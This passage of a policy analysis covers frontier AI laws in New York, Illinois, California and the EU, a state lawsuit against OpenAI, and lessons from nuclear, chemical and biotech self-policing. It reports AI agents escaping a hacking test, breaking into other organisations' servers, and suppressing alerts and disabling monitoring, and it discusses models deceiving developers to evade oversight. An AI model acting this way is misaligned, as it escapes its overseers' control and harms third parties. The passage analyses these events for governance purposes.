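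New York and Illinois also forbid a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. This differs from licensing because officials do not have to judge the model before they accept the statement, which mainly lists names, addresses, owners and contacts. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day.

The Illinois audit is more serious. Critics of the White House Accord complained that it didn't define who is qualified to audit a laboratory or what independence means. The Illinois text has at least partial answers:

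- The auditor needs demonstrated competence, including experience with people who have technical expertise in frontier safety.
- The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result.
- The auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what the company has published.
- The report has to describe the method, the evidence, any conflicts of interest and any material departures from the law.
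- The developer must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from self-reported compliance to independent verification. The Illinois law could already affect which evaluators the companies choose. Accenture, for example, runs a joint business group with Anthropic. The law doesn't define "financial interest", but a court could easily decide that a joint business is one, so Anthropic would take a risk by hiring Accenture for this audit.

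The audit's weak point is that it measures whether the developer has substantially complied with the section on frameworks, which is easy if the framework is undemanding. An auditor could find that a developer followed every word of its framework and still think the framework was dangerous. The law calls for recommendations on how to improve compliance, not on how to make the models safer.

The state may also learn less than the auditor. The developer sends officials a redacted report, and redactions also apply when officials ask for access. The developer can require the auditor to work on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. It can make redactions only for trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security or legal reasons, and it must describe and justify them. These terms are better than the ones OpenAI gave Transluce.

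Illinois law has outsiders check the company, while the European Code has them test the model. The July attack suggests that a good regime needs both kinds of check, because the agents' behaviour and the staff's response to the alarms were separate failures.

California has also debated who should do the checking. SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, proposed that the state approve private organisations to certify AI developers. Certified companies would have gained a defence in some lawsuits over harm caused by their models. This would have given companies a reason to seek outside checks without requiring them to, but also a reason to choose the most lenient certifier, and it could have made it harder for victims to win compensation. AB 1405, a bill from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, proposed a public register of AI auditors, a way to report their misconduct and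 limits on taking jobs with companies they had just audited. Rules like these would be useful under any audit law, because auditors are less independent when they hope to work for the companies they audit.

### Whether the laws cover internal use

All three American laws place light requirements on developers' internal use of their own models. In New York and Illinois, a large developer's framework must explain how it manages catastrophic risk from this use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of that risk, normally every three months. The summaries are confidential, which makes companies more willing to be frank but prevents the public from checking whether they were. California requires similar summaries.

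European law is less clear about models that a company keeps for its own use. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. A recital, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the Act, says the duties also shouldn't apply to a company's own model if the company uses it purely for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others, and if people's rights are unaffected. But signatories of the Code promise to assess risks throughout a model's development if they mean to sell it. OpenAI didn't intend to release the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face, so that model may have been outside the European rules. A lawyer for the Commission could argue that a model that helps build a commercial product is essential to that product, but it isn't clear whether that argument would succeed.

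### One incident under four laws

The table shows what the four laws would require in an invented case, treating all of them as fully in force. A developer with revenue of $2 billion has trained a model using 2 × 10²⁶ operations and plans to sell it later. On 11 March, its agents escape from a hacking test and break into another company's servers, causing $5 million of damage but no injuries. Staff discover the break-in on 20 March.

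| | Before the incident | During it | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Notify the Commission that the model has passed the threshold; assess and reduce its risks | No express duty to stop the test | If the Act applies before the model is on sale, report a serious incident; the Code's limit for a serious cyber breach is 5 days, or 25 March |
| California | Publish and follow a framework that covers internal use; send summaries of internal risk assessments | Follow the framework | Report by 4 April, if the incident meets a narrow definition |
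| New York | The same, and file a disclosure statement | Follow the framework | Report by 23 March, on the same condition |
| Illinois | The same as New York, and hire a yearly auditor | Follow the framework | Report by 23 March, on the same condition; the next audit may examine what happened |

The condition in the last column decides most of the case. New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in four ways, and California's definition is essentially the same:

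1. Somebody gets at a model's weights without permission, and death or injury follows.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true, which means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury follows.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

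Nobody was hurt in the hypothetical case, and $5 million is 0.5% of the damage threshold, so only the fourth definition could apply. Escaping from a closed environment doesn't necessarily involve deception. If the agents falsified records to fool the company's monitors, the case for reporting is much stronger, but the company still has to decide whether this "materially" increased the risk. A cautious company would report the incident, but one that preferred not to could get legal advice that it didn't have to. It could make much the same argument about the attack on Hugging Face.

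New York's original law would have covered this incident far more easily, because it did not require a death before an incident became reportable. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, reportable incidents under the 2025 version included a model acting autonomously without a user's request, or a critical failure of technical controls, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act* (2025) reports that this version would also have banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It came closer than any current American law to giving the state a say over a model's release.

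Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Her objection was reasonable for the ban, because nobody has agreed on how to measure an unreasonable risk. But the amended law, which copies California's definitions, also dropped the wider duty to report, even though a report costs a company very little.

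New York may be able to fix some of this without another vote. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the law gives rulemaking power to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The statute lets that office consider more reporting requirements that would improve safety and transparency. New York's lawyers would have to determine whether the office could use this power to make companies report near misses.

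During an incident, the American laws mostly enforce what a company has already promised. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause an activity after a serious alert unless they can quickly show that the alert is false. If OpenAI put this rule in its published framework, a state could fine it for ignoring the rule. But neither the New York nor the Illinois law requires a company to include such a rule.

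Employees might report what their company doesn't. The Illinois law protects staff who assess or manage critical safety incidents when they report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the state, a federal authority or someone in the company with authority to deal with it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The law's whistleblower section doesn't mention disclosures to outside evaluators, so it would not clearly have covered Tomek Korbak's conversations with METR. New York's AI statute has no whistleblower section.

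### Enforcement before the lawsuit

The first public dispute over SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, claimed that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, without safeguards that its own framework required. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber ability with long-range autonomy (the ability to work alone for long periods). OpenAI believed this model lacked that autonomy, but conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous".

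OpenAI may have been right about what it had meant to promise. But a law that holds companies to their own commitments is only as clear as the wording those companies choose. It is easy to show that a laboratory broke a precise commitment, but almost impossible if it promised only to act "as appropriate".

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and its commercial company, OpenAI Group PBC, in a San Francisco court. According to Reuters, it was the first suit by a state over the cyberattacks. No court has ruled on the allegations.

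California makes two claims against OpenAI. The first is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The Attorney General alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while it removed safeguards and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. The second claim is public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports the state's argument that the damage unsafe tests could do to companies, public bodies and people online outweighs any benefit to society.

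The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's models got non-public data from Australian government websites in June, and that agents compromised the company's own critical systems. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) adds that the suit cites OpenAI's own early October report that agents in internal use could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

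Bonta called the July attack "only one of 80 known incidents". His figure reflects the claim that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and International Business Times UK points out that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. In its published timeline, OpenAI instead credits an internal alert, three days after Hugging Face had made the attack public. A trial could settle this, because the state could demand internal records and question staff under oath, which the invited investigators could not do.

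California wants an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something. It also wants OpenAI to return money or property gained through unfair competition and give up profits from the alleged misconduct. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) says the suit would force OpenAI to adopt monitoring systems and secure testing environments. A judge would write those requirements, which would be the closest thing to a compulsory testing standard that any American laboratory has faced.

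The state also asks for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so the total depends mostly on how the court counts violations. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation, the two defendants would together owe $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), which is less than the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53. If each customer misled by a statement counted as one violation, a million such customers would bring the total to $2.5 billion per defendant.

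### The alleged obstruction and OpenAI's answer

Bonta's office opened a formal investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. International Business Times UK dates the subpoena to October. The state alleges that OpenAI thwarted the inquiry by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. According to the complaint, quoted in Johnson's (2026) *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, the material OpenAI provided included "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages.

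If this is true, OpenAI's openness looks more selective. METR and Redwood had investigated the July attack on terms that OpenAI agreed to, but a company doesn't get to choose the questions in a subpoena. There may be innocent explanations, since companies often object to the breadth of a subpoena and negotiate what they must hand over. The public has also seen only the state's side of these exchanges.

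OpenAI's main answer is that it is being singled out. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, its spokesman Drew Pusateri said the suit concerns a challenge "identified by every major AI lab". He pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published, its stronger safeguards and its new framework for identifying misbehaviour by agents. He said OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to.

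The first part of this answer accurately describes the industry, since Anthropic's models had also broken into other organisations' systems. It seems weak as a legal defence, because a company can't excuse its own misleading statement by showing that its rivals have similar problems. It is a better argument about policy, because an order against OpenAI would bind only OpenAI, and Anthropic or xAI could continue testing as before unless the state sued them too.

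### Why the state used general law

The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, not SB 53. SB 53's limits probably explain this. The July attack fits its definition of a critical safety incident poorly, as the invented case shows. It provides for fines, whereas the state wants to change how OpenAI tests its models and to take back profits. General law also covers statements and conduct unrelated to a published framework, including an attack by a model that nobody outside the company could use.

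The choice doesn't rule out SB 53. California's Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" practices, so a state can use it to sue over violations of other statutes. The complaint alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. If any of those policies were part of OpenAI's published framework, the same facts could support a claim under SB 53.

States without a frontier AI law can still use general law. In August 2026 a coalition of attorneys general wrote to Sam Altman that OpenAI may have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws, according to City & State Pennsylvania (2026). The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* shows that the coalition includes Pennsylvania, which isn't one of the three states with a frontier AI law. Peter Wildeford's argument that existing law covers a lot now looks stronger.

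But the suit came four months after the attack, and a final judgment could take years. It also depended on a public and embarrassing event. A state can't easily sue over a dangerous test that happened to go well, although a safety regulator would want to know about such tests.

### Objections to the laws

Cost is the easiest objection to answer for the laws as written. Most of the duties apply only above $500 million of revenue, and New York's legislature found that the major developers already publish frameworks voluntarily. Even a $5 million audit would cost a company at that threshold 1% of a year's revenue. The large costs would come from delaying a product, which none of the American laws forces a company to do. The objection would therefore be stronger against a law that gave an official a veto over releases.

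Companies also complain about differing state rules. Levi and colleagues describe an "emerging patchwork" of state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's lawyers take nearly the opposite view of the same three statutes. They call them substantially harmonised and, in effect, a national standard, since developers will offer their models everywhere. The texts of the statutes support the lawyers' view. New York and Illinois share most of their definitions word for word, and the remaining differences are manageable. For example, a company that reports every incident within 72 hours will also meet California's 15-day deadline. The patchwork could become a serious problem if twenty states each wrote their own audit requirements, but that hasn't happened.

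A better objection is that the laws are slow to revise. All three identify frontier models by the computing power used in training, which has already become a less reliable guide to what a model can do. Fisher Phillips notes that California's Department of Technology must begin yearly reviews of the main definitions by January 2027. The department can recommend changes, but the legislature may still have to make them. New York's office can write some rules itself, which is faster.

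The delay before the laws take effect may matter more. Illinois' first audits come about 18 months after the governor signed the law. Bengio and colleagues reported that the length of the programming tasks agents could reliably complete had been doubling at least every eight months. At that rate, the tasks would be nearly five times as long by January 2028. Progress could slow, and the measure covers only some coding work, but the auditors will probably examine models quite unlike those the legislators had in mind. The first state report on the Illinois law isn't due until January 2029.

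The most damaging objection to the American laws is that they largely copy company policy. They require a developer to write a framework and follow it. A developer that weakens its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause and publicly explained why, so these rules would hardly have hindered it.

Defenders can reply that a legal duty is still better than a promise. A company risks a fine if it quietly ignores its framework or makes a materially false statement about following it. xAI or Meta can't stop publishing a framework after a bad year. These are real gains, and they add almost no burden for careful companies. They would be larger if the law set a minimum standard for what a framework must promise, because the safest legal strategy at present is to promise less. Europe avoids part of this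 problem by writing some of the duties into law.

### Federal attempts to override state law

The federal government has tried several times to stop states from regulating AI. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on enforcing any state law about AI. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* records that the ban failed in July. That November, 36 attorneys general from both parties opposed a second attempt, this one made through the annual defence bill.

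President Trump then turned to an executive order in December 2025. Government Technology reported that states that didn't comply risked losing federal money for broadband. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so its force depends on threats like this one and on lawsuits. The threat evidently didn't deter New York or Illinois. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act within days of the order, and Illinois passed SB 315 the following May by 52 votes to 5 in its Senate and 110 to 0 in its House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Those margins show that some Republicans supported the audits too.

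Only Congress or the courts can remove these laws. In mid-November 2026, Reuters reported that federal legislators were still debating what to do, and that one proposed bill would require independent security audits. New York and Illinois have prepared for a federal law. New York's office can accept a federal standard on incident reporting in place of its own if the federal one is at least equivalent. Illinois will accept a federal substitute for its whole act only if the substitute also requires independent audits.

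A federal law that simply cancelled the state statutes would end the Illinois audits, possibly before the first one. Its effect on California's suit would depend on the wording, since a ban on state laws "about AI" might not affect ordinary consumer protection and nuisance law.

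## How self-policing fared in nuclear power, chemicals and genetic engineering

If Congress cancels the state laws, safety at American AI laboratories will again depend mostly on the companies. Other experts and firms have policed their own dangerous work, with very different results. American nuclear operators built a strict inspection system after an accident in 1979. Chemical companies adopted a code of conduct after a far deadlier accident, but pollution fell no faster at the companies that signed it than at those that didn't. Biologists stopped some of their experiments in 1974, before the work had hurt anyone.

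### Peer inspection in nuclear power

In 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, alongside strict government standards. That December, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit whose board consists mainly of their chief executives.

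The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO around 2010 as a possible model for oil companies. INPO then inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years, with teams of about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that inspection only. They spent two weeks on the plant's data, two weeks on site and a week or two on the report. They also watched the plant's staff do simulator exercises. INPO avoided checklists because it thought they encouraged people to tick boxes.

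The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) grades each site from 1 (the best) to 5. Once a year, its president meets the utilities' chief executives in a private room and tells them every site's grade. The chief executive of a site with a 4 has to explain it to the others on the spot, and a site with a 5 has to shut down. At the time of this account, there were 26 chief executives, and no site had received a 5 since the late 1980s. INPO also holds a dinner where it congratulates only the sites with a 1, which one former nuclear executive compared to winning an Academy Award.

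A bad grade also makes a utility's insurance more expensive. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by the utilities it covers, insures plants against damage and interruptions, and charges less for the sites with the best INPO grades. A utility that left INPO would have to show NEIL that it had equivalent oversight, and would probably lose its cover. As of the oil spill commission's report, no utility had left INPO.

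The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, backs up INPO and can order a plant to shut down. INPO keeps its grades from the public, but it tells the NRC about serious problems at particular plants. In December 1984, INPO inspectors began reporting such problems at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania where some employees were sleeping on the job. The response from Philadelphia Electric, which ran the plant, didn't satisfy INPO, whose concerns prompted the NRC to order a shutdown. An industry panel convened by INPO then condemned the company's restart plan, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

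Peach Bottom made INPO's reputation. But the whole process took more than three years, and the NRC closed the plant, not INPO.

### Whether INPO made reactors safer

Joseph Rees' *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the best-known study of INPO, presents it as a surprising success. The title refers to the utilities' position after Three Mile Island, when one badly run plant could ruin all of them.

The safety figures fit this account. By 2010 the industry had significantly reduced its automatic emergency shutdowns, and what the oil spill commission calls collective radiation accident rates had fallen to a sixth of their 1980s level. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, writes that the country has had no nuclear accident since INPO began. He also cites a 1998 MIT study that modelled INPO's effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output.

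It is much harder to show that INPO caused the improvement. The regulator was responding to Three Mile Island at the same time, and operators were gaining experience. Operators also had a commercial reason to avoid emergency shutdowns, because even a very simple one costs roughly $10 million, according to an INPO executive Camacho interviewed. Every utility joined INPO, so researchers have no non-members to compare them with.

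The absence of accidents proves less than it seems to. If about 100 reactors have run for 46 years, they have accumulated 4,600 reactor-years. A rule of thumb for events that haven't happened then puts the true accident rate below 3/4,600, or about one per 1,500 reactor-years. For a fleet of 100 reactors, that limit is one accident every 15 years on average, so the record doesn't rule out a rate of one every 20 years.

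The Union of Concerned Scientists has said that INPO inspects some plants with too little rigour, and has asked whether an industry-funded body can be impartial. The Project on Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) argued that the nuclear industry can't be trusted to regulate itself and that the NRC was too weak, or not committed enough, to regulate it instead. These criticisms are hard to settle because INPO's grades are secret, so the public can't compare what it found with what later went wrong.

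INPO probably helped on balance. It had qualified inspectors because it paid salaries comparable to the industry's, from a budget that was $99 million in 2010. It is still substantial, with 300 staff and about 60 people on loan, according to Gallier (2026) in *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a chemical leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so careful companies suffered for the behaviour of careless ones. Jennifer Nash, who has studied industry codes of conduct, finds that trade associations impose them only in industries that the public distrusts or considers unsafe.

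The main American trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted a programme called Responsible Care in October 1989. Every member had to accept ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes prescribed practices but not results. One called for an "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", which a company could have met by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress each year, with no outside check required. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by the end of the 1990s the association had not expelled anyone for falling short.

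*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether this worked, using the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database to which factories must report their toxic chemical emissions. The sample covered 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Of these firms, 130 belonged to Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

Some chemicals are far more harmful per pound than others, so the researchers weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity. A pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a facility of a given size and type would normally emit in a given year, and scored each facility by how far it was above or below that amount. Members tended to be large companies, so comparing total emissions alone would have made them look dirtier than they were.

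Members were dirtier than non-members even after this adjustment. They were also larger and better known, so they had more to gain from a better public image. After joining, they improved more slowly than non-members relative to similar facilities.

That last result is tentative. In a second analysis, King and Lenox controlled for every lasting difference between firms, and the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. But this analysis relies on the few firms that joined or left between 1990 and 1996. King and Lenox advise caution about claiming that Responsible Care slowed its members down, though they are more confident that it didn't speed them up.

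Their explanation is that companies with poor records could join opportunistically, getting the credit while doing little of the work. Membership could act as a "smoke screen", because it made good and bad companies look alike to people who might otherwise have put pressure on the bad ones. Emissions across the industry began to fall faster after 1990, but non-members accounted for the change, possibly because regulators and campaigners turned their attention to them.

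King and Lenox measured routine pollution, which is an important limit because Responsible Care was a response to the catastrophic accident at Bhopal. They didn't use accidents as a measure because accidents are too rare to reveal much about a single firm. Members could have become better at preventing another Bhopal without emitting any less. Toxicity-weighted emissions from the whole industry also fell by nearly half over the period, so the companies that improved more slowly were still improving.

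The association later strengthened the programme. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry replied that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says, citing a federal report, that his research with Lenox directly helped improve Responsible Care. He now thinks effective programmes need either the threat of regulation or pressure from campaigners, and that the better ones often use outsiders to check compliance. The 2000 study can't show how much outside checks help, because its data end before the chemical industry introduced them.

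### The pause in genetic engineering

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique known as recombinant DNA. Some worried that a modified organism might escape from a laboratory and cause harm. They raised the issue at a scientific meeting in June 1973, and the following April the National Academy of Sciences formed a committee under the biochemist Paul Berg. According to *Asilomar Conference*, an encyclopedia article, the committee recommended a temporary moratorium on the most dangerous experiments, a committee at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to draft guidelines, and an international conference.

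The conference met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide whether to end the moratorium. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, 150 scientists attended, along with lawyers and 16 journalists. The participants concluded, though not unanimously, that research should continue under strict guidelines.

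The NIH committee first met immediately after the Asilomar conference, and the NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines were not regulations, but the NIH paid for most of the research they covered and required the laboratories it funded to follow them. In about two years, voluntary restraint had become a condition of NIH funding. Scientists who had voted against the majority at Asilomar, or had not attended, now had to comply or find another funder.

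The guidelines didn't bind companies that used their own money, or scientists abroad, whose governments made their own rules. They also didn't satisfy everyone at home. On the day they came out, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a heated televised debate on banning the research altogether, including at Harvard and MIT. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015) describes the meeting and explains that the NIH later relaxed its rules because laboratories gained experience and the dangers did not appear.

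Relaxing the 1976 guidelines took longer than it should have. They had no clear procedure for revision, so proposals to change them could look like attempts to break them. The NIH did not loosen them quickly until the early 1980s. Even so, the moratorium and the guidelines together probably delayed the field by no more than two or three years, which is fairly modest given that they ruled out a danger nobody could assess in advance.

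Genetic engineering gives the most support of the three cases to early caution led by experts. The biologists acted on a risk that was still theoretical, gave up some of their own experiments, and invited journalists to watch the debate. Baskin, Gatter and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Regulation of Science*, use the history of the guidelines to argue that scientists can regulate themselves, though they admit that then-recent events, including incidents at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2014, seem to be evidence against this.

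But the biologists had an easier task than AI companies do. A moratorium delayed their work by some months, and few of them had a product to sell because there was little private research. They also never had to hold back from experiments that had proved both dangerous and valuable, because experience made the rules look less necessary each year.

### What the three cases have in common with AI

In nuclear power and genetic engineering, somebody could withhold something that members needed, whether an operating licence, insurance or a grant. Nobody used that kind of power to enforce Responsible Care. Three cases can't prove that this made the difference, because they also differ in other ways:

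| | Nuclear power | Chemicals | Genetic engineering | Frontier AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays for one member's accident | All reactor owners share the bill | Mainly the company responsible | Mainly the laboratory responsible | Mainly the company responsible and its victims |
| Ease of inspection | High: fixed sites and few designs | Moderate: factories had to report emissions | Moderate: many laboratories, but most relied on one funder | High for data centres, low for models |
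| Regulator in reserve | The NRC can close a plant | Regulators existed but didn't enforce the codes | The NIH could withhold money | The EU can withdraw a model; US states can mostly fine or sue |
| Speed of change | Slow | Slow | Fast | Very fast |
| Number of firms | 26 utilities | About 1,500 | Many laboratories | Roughly 5 to 10 |

*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* draws on nuclear power and aviation to argue that industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum can serve an important function in AI. The table gives this some support, mainly in its last row.

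### Sharing the cost of an accident

Nuclear operators are financially responsible for each other to an unusual degree. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, every licensed operator may have to pay an extra premium after a major accident at any operator's plant, as Reddy explains in an essay on AI insurance. NEIL can also charge its members up to ten times their annual premium after heavy losses, according to Bermuda Reinsurance Magazine's *Nuclear power insurers ratings are affirmed*.

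Some numbers, mostly invented, show why this makes inspection worthwhile. Suppose that each of 26 utilities has to pay $400 million if any one of them has a serious accident, and that each has a 0.5% chance of one every year. A utility's expected annual bill for accidents at the other 25 is

25 × 0.005 × $400 million = $50 million.

If inspections cut the risk by a tenth, the utility saves $5 million a year. INPO's actual budget of $99 million came to about $3.8 million for each of its 26 utilities, so the utility in this example would save more than it paid to have its neighbours inspected.

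AI companies have no such arrangement. If OpenAI's agents damage a hospital, Anthropic and xAI owe nothing, and they might gain some of OpenAI's customers. The companies do share a reputation. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that a whole industry often suffers when it fails to regulate itself. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, expects an "AI Three Mile Island" to hurt every developer. But chemical companies were in roughly the same position, and some of them still joined Responsible Care and did very little.

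Trout proposes to fill the gap by making developers insure against catastrophic risks, ideally through a specialised mutual like NEIL. He works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in the idea, though he says the company didn't fund the research. The nuclear record suggests that insurance alone wouldn't be enough. The standard policy for the shared premiums, reproduced in eCFR's *§ 140.109 Appendix I*, took effect in August 1977. Utilities still tended to act independently for the next year and a half, and they created INPO only after Three Mile Island had shown them that they might have to pay those premiums.

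### What an inspector can see

A nuclear inspector visits a plant that stays in one place, uses one of a few known designs and runs in much the same way from year to year. Frontier AI may be easier to oversee in some respects. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that governments could concentrate on five to ten companies, because the most capable models need huge, visible data centres and a steady supply of advanced chips. Many steps in making those chips involve only one to three companies, whereas each type of equipment on the international list of sensitive nuclear goods has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

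This makes it fairly easy to find out who could be training a powerful model, but reveals very little about what the model will do. A data centre looks the same from the outside whether its agents are writing software or breaking into Hugging Face. AI evaluators also still disagree about what to measure, whereas INPO's inspectors know what a well-run plant looks like.

Peer inspection would be even harder to copy. INPO can borrow about two-thirds of each inspection team from the industry because its members gain little by hiding good practices from each other. A Google engineer on a team inspecting OpenAI would see the secrets Google most wants. The official in charge of offshore drilling described a milder version of this problem to the oil spill commission, warning that oil companies might be reluctant to reveal confidential technology to each other. The AI industry would probably need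 permanent inspectors with no job at a rival to return to, and would have to pay them enough to stay.

### A regulator in reserve

King and Lenox quote Rees calling the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". They count only two cases in which INPO passed its own assessment of a plant to the NRC, one of which led to a shutdown. But utilities know that INPO could go to the NRC if they ignore its advice, so INPO can usually rely on persuasion.

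Self-policing has gone badly where this threat was missing. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. It ended the programme in 2008, after banks such as Bear Stearns had failed to prepare for a fall in house prices, and the SEC's chairman called it "fundamentally flawed". Offshore oil allows a better comparison, because many of the same companies work in both US and European waters. From 2004 to 2009 workers in US waters died at more than four times the European rate per hour worked. The oil spill commission attributed this to differences in culture and regulation. US regulators took many of their standards from the industry's own trade association, which also lobbied against stricter rules.

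Europe has a regulator that can step in if AI laboratories' self-policing fails, though mostly for models already on the market. In the United States, the closest equivalent is California's suit against OpenAI, which came only after the attack. AI also has no funder like the NIH, since the laboratories get their money from investors and customers, who mostly want the next model sooner.

Having a regulator is not enough if it treats good self-policing as a reason to do less. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does", and has justified plans for fewer inspections by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. He may be right about the culture, but INPO's members listen to it partly because the NRC is watching, so the NRC could weaken INPO by inspecting less.

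### How fast the rules have to change

INPO's two-year gap between inspections is reasonable for a reactor that runs for decades, but it is too long for AI models. At the growth rate that Bengio and colleagues' figures imply, the length of the programming tasks agents can handle will increase about eightfold between inspections.

Aviation, Peter Wildeford's example of voluntary practice turning into law, was slower still. According to the oil spill commission, the number of major accidents a year fell to about a quarter of its earlier level between 1955 and 1991, while flights increased ten- to twentyfold. Accidents per flight therefore fell at least thirtyfold, but this took 36 years and lessons from a great many crashes.

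Genetic engineering is a closer match to AI in its speed of progress. In her study of Asilomar, Katja Grace notes that the technique was only a few years old in 1975 and progressing quickly. The biologists coped by starting with strict rules. When those rules fell behind the science, they delayed some harmless experiments. Voluntary rules for AI mostly start loose, in the hope that companies will tighten them as models become more dangerous. If they fall behind, the models will be more dangerous than the safeguards were designed to handle. Anthropic's ambiguous biology tests also suggest that companies may not get clear evidence of danger in time to tighten the rules.

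### How many companies have to agree

AI's clearest advantage for self-policing is that few companies are involved. In a group of 1,500, each company can hope that nobody will notice if it does nothing. The White House Accord showed that six companies can fit around a table, and they could be gathered privately once a year to hear a safety grade read out for each.

It is less certain that AI companies would care about the grade. Regulation limited economic competition between nuclear utilities, so they lost little by helping a weak one. Each AI company would be hearing about the weaknesses of its closest rivals. But utilities weren't inclined to cooperate before 1979 either. Officials who remembered that period told Rees that each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself", and an accident changed the utilities' minds within months.

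A small group is also useful only as long as it includes everyone who matters, and INPO now has trouble with this. When Camacho wrote in April 2026, only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Several others said they might join later, and most of the leading reactor developers outside the pilot had at least begun talks. An adviser to one startup, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit before the company knew what oversight the NRC would require. These companies have never run a plant, so they haven't seen what INPO's inspections could save them, and no accident has yet made them feel responsible for each other.

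## What stronger institutions would have to be able to do

INPO's inspectors reported the problems at Peach Bottom, but the plant closed only when the NRC ordered it to. A stronger system for AI would probably divide the work similarly, because the people best at finding faults aren't always the right people to order a company to stop.

### Five functions

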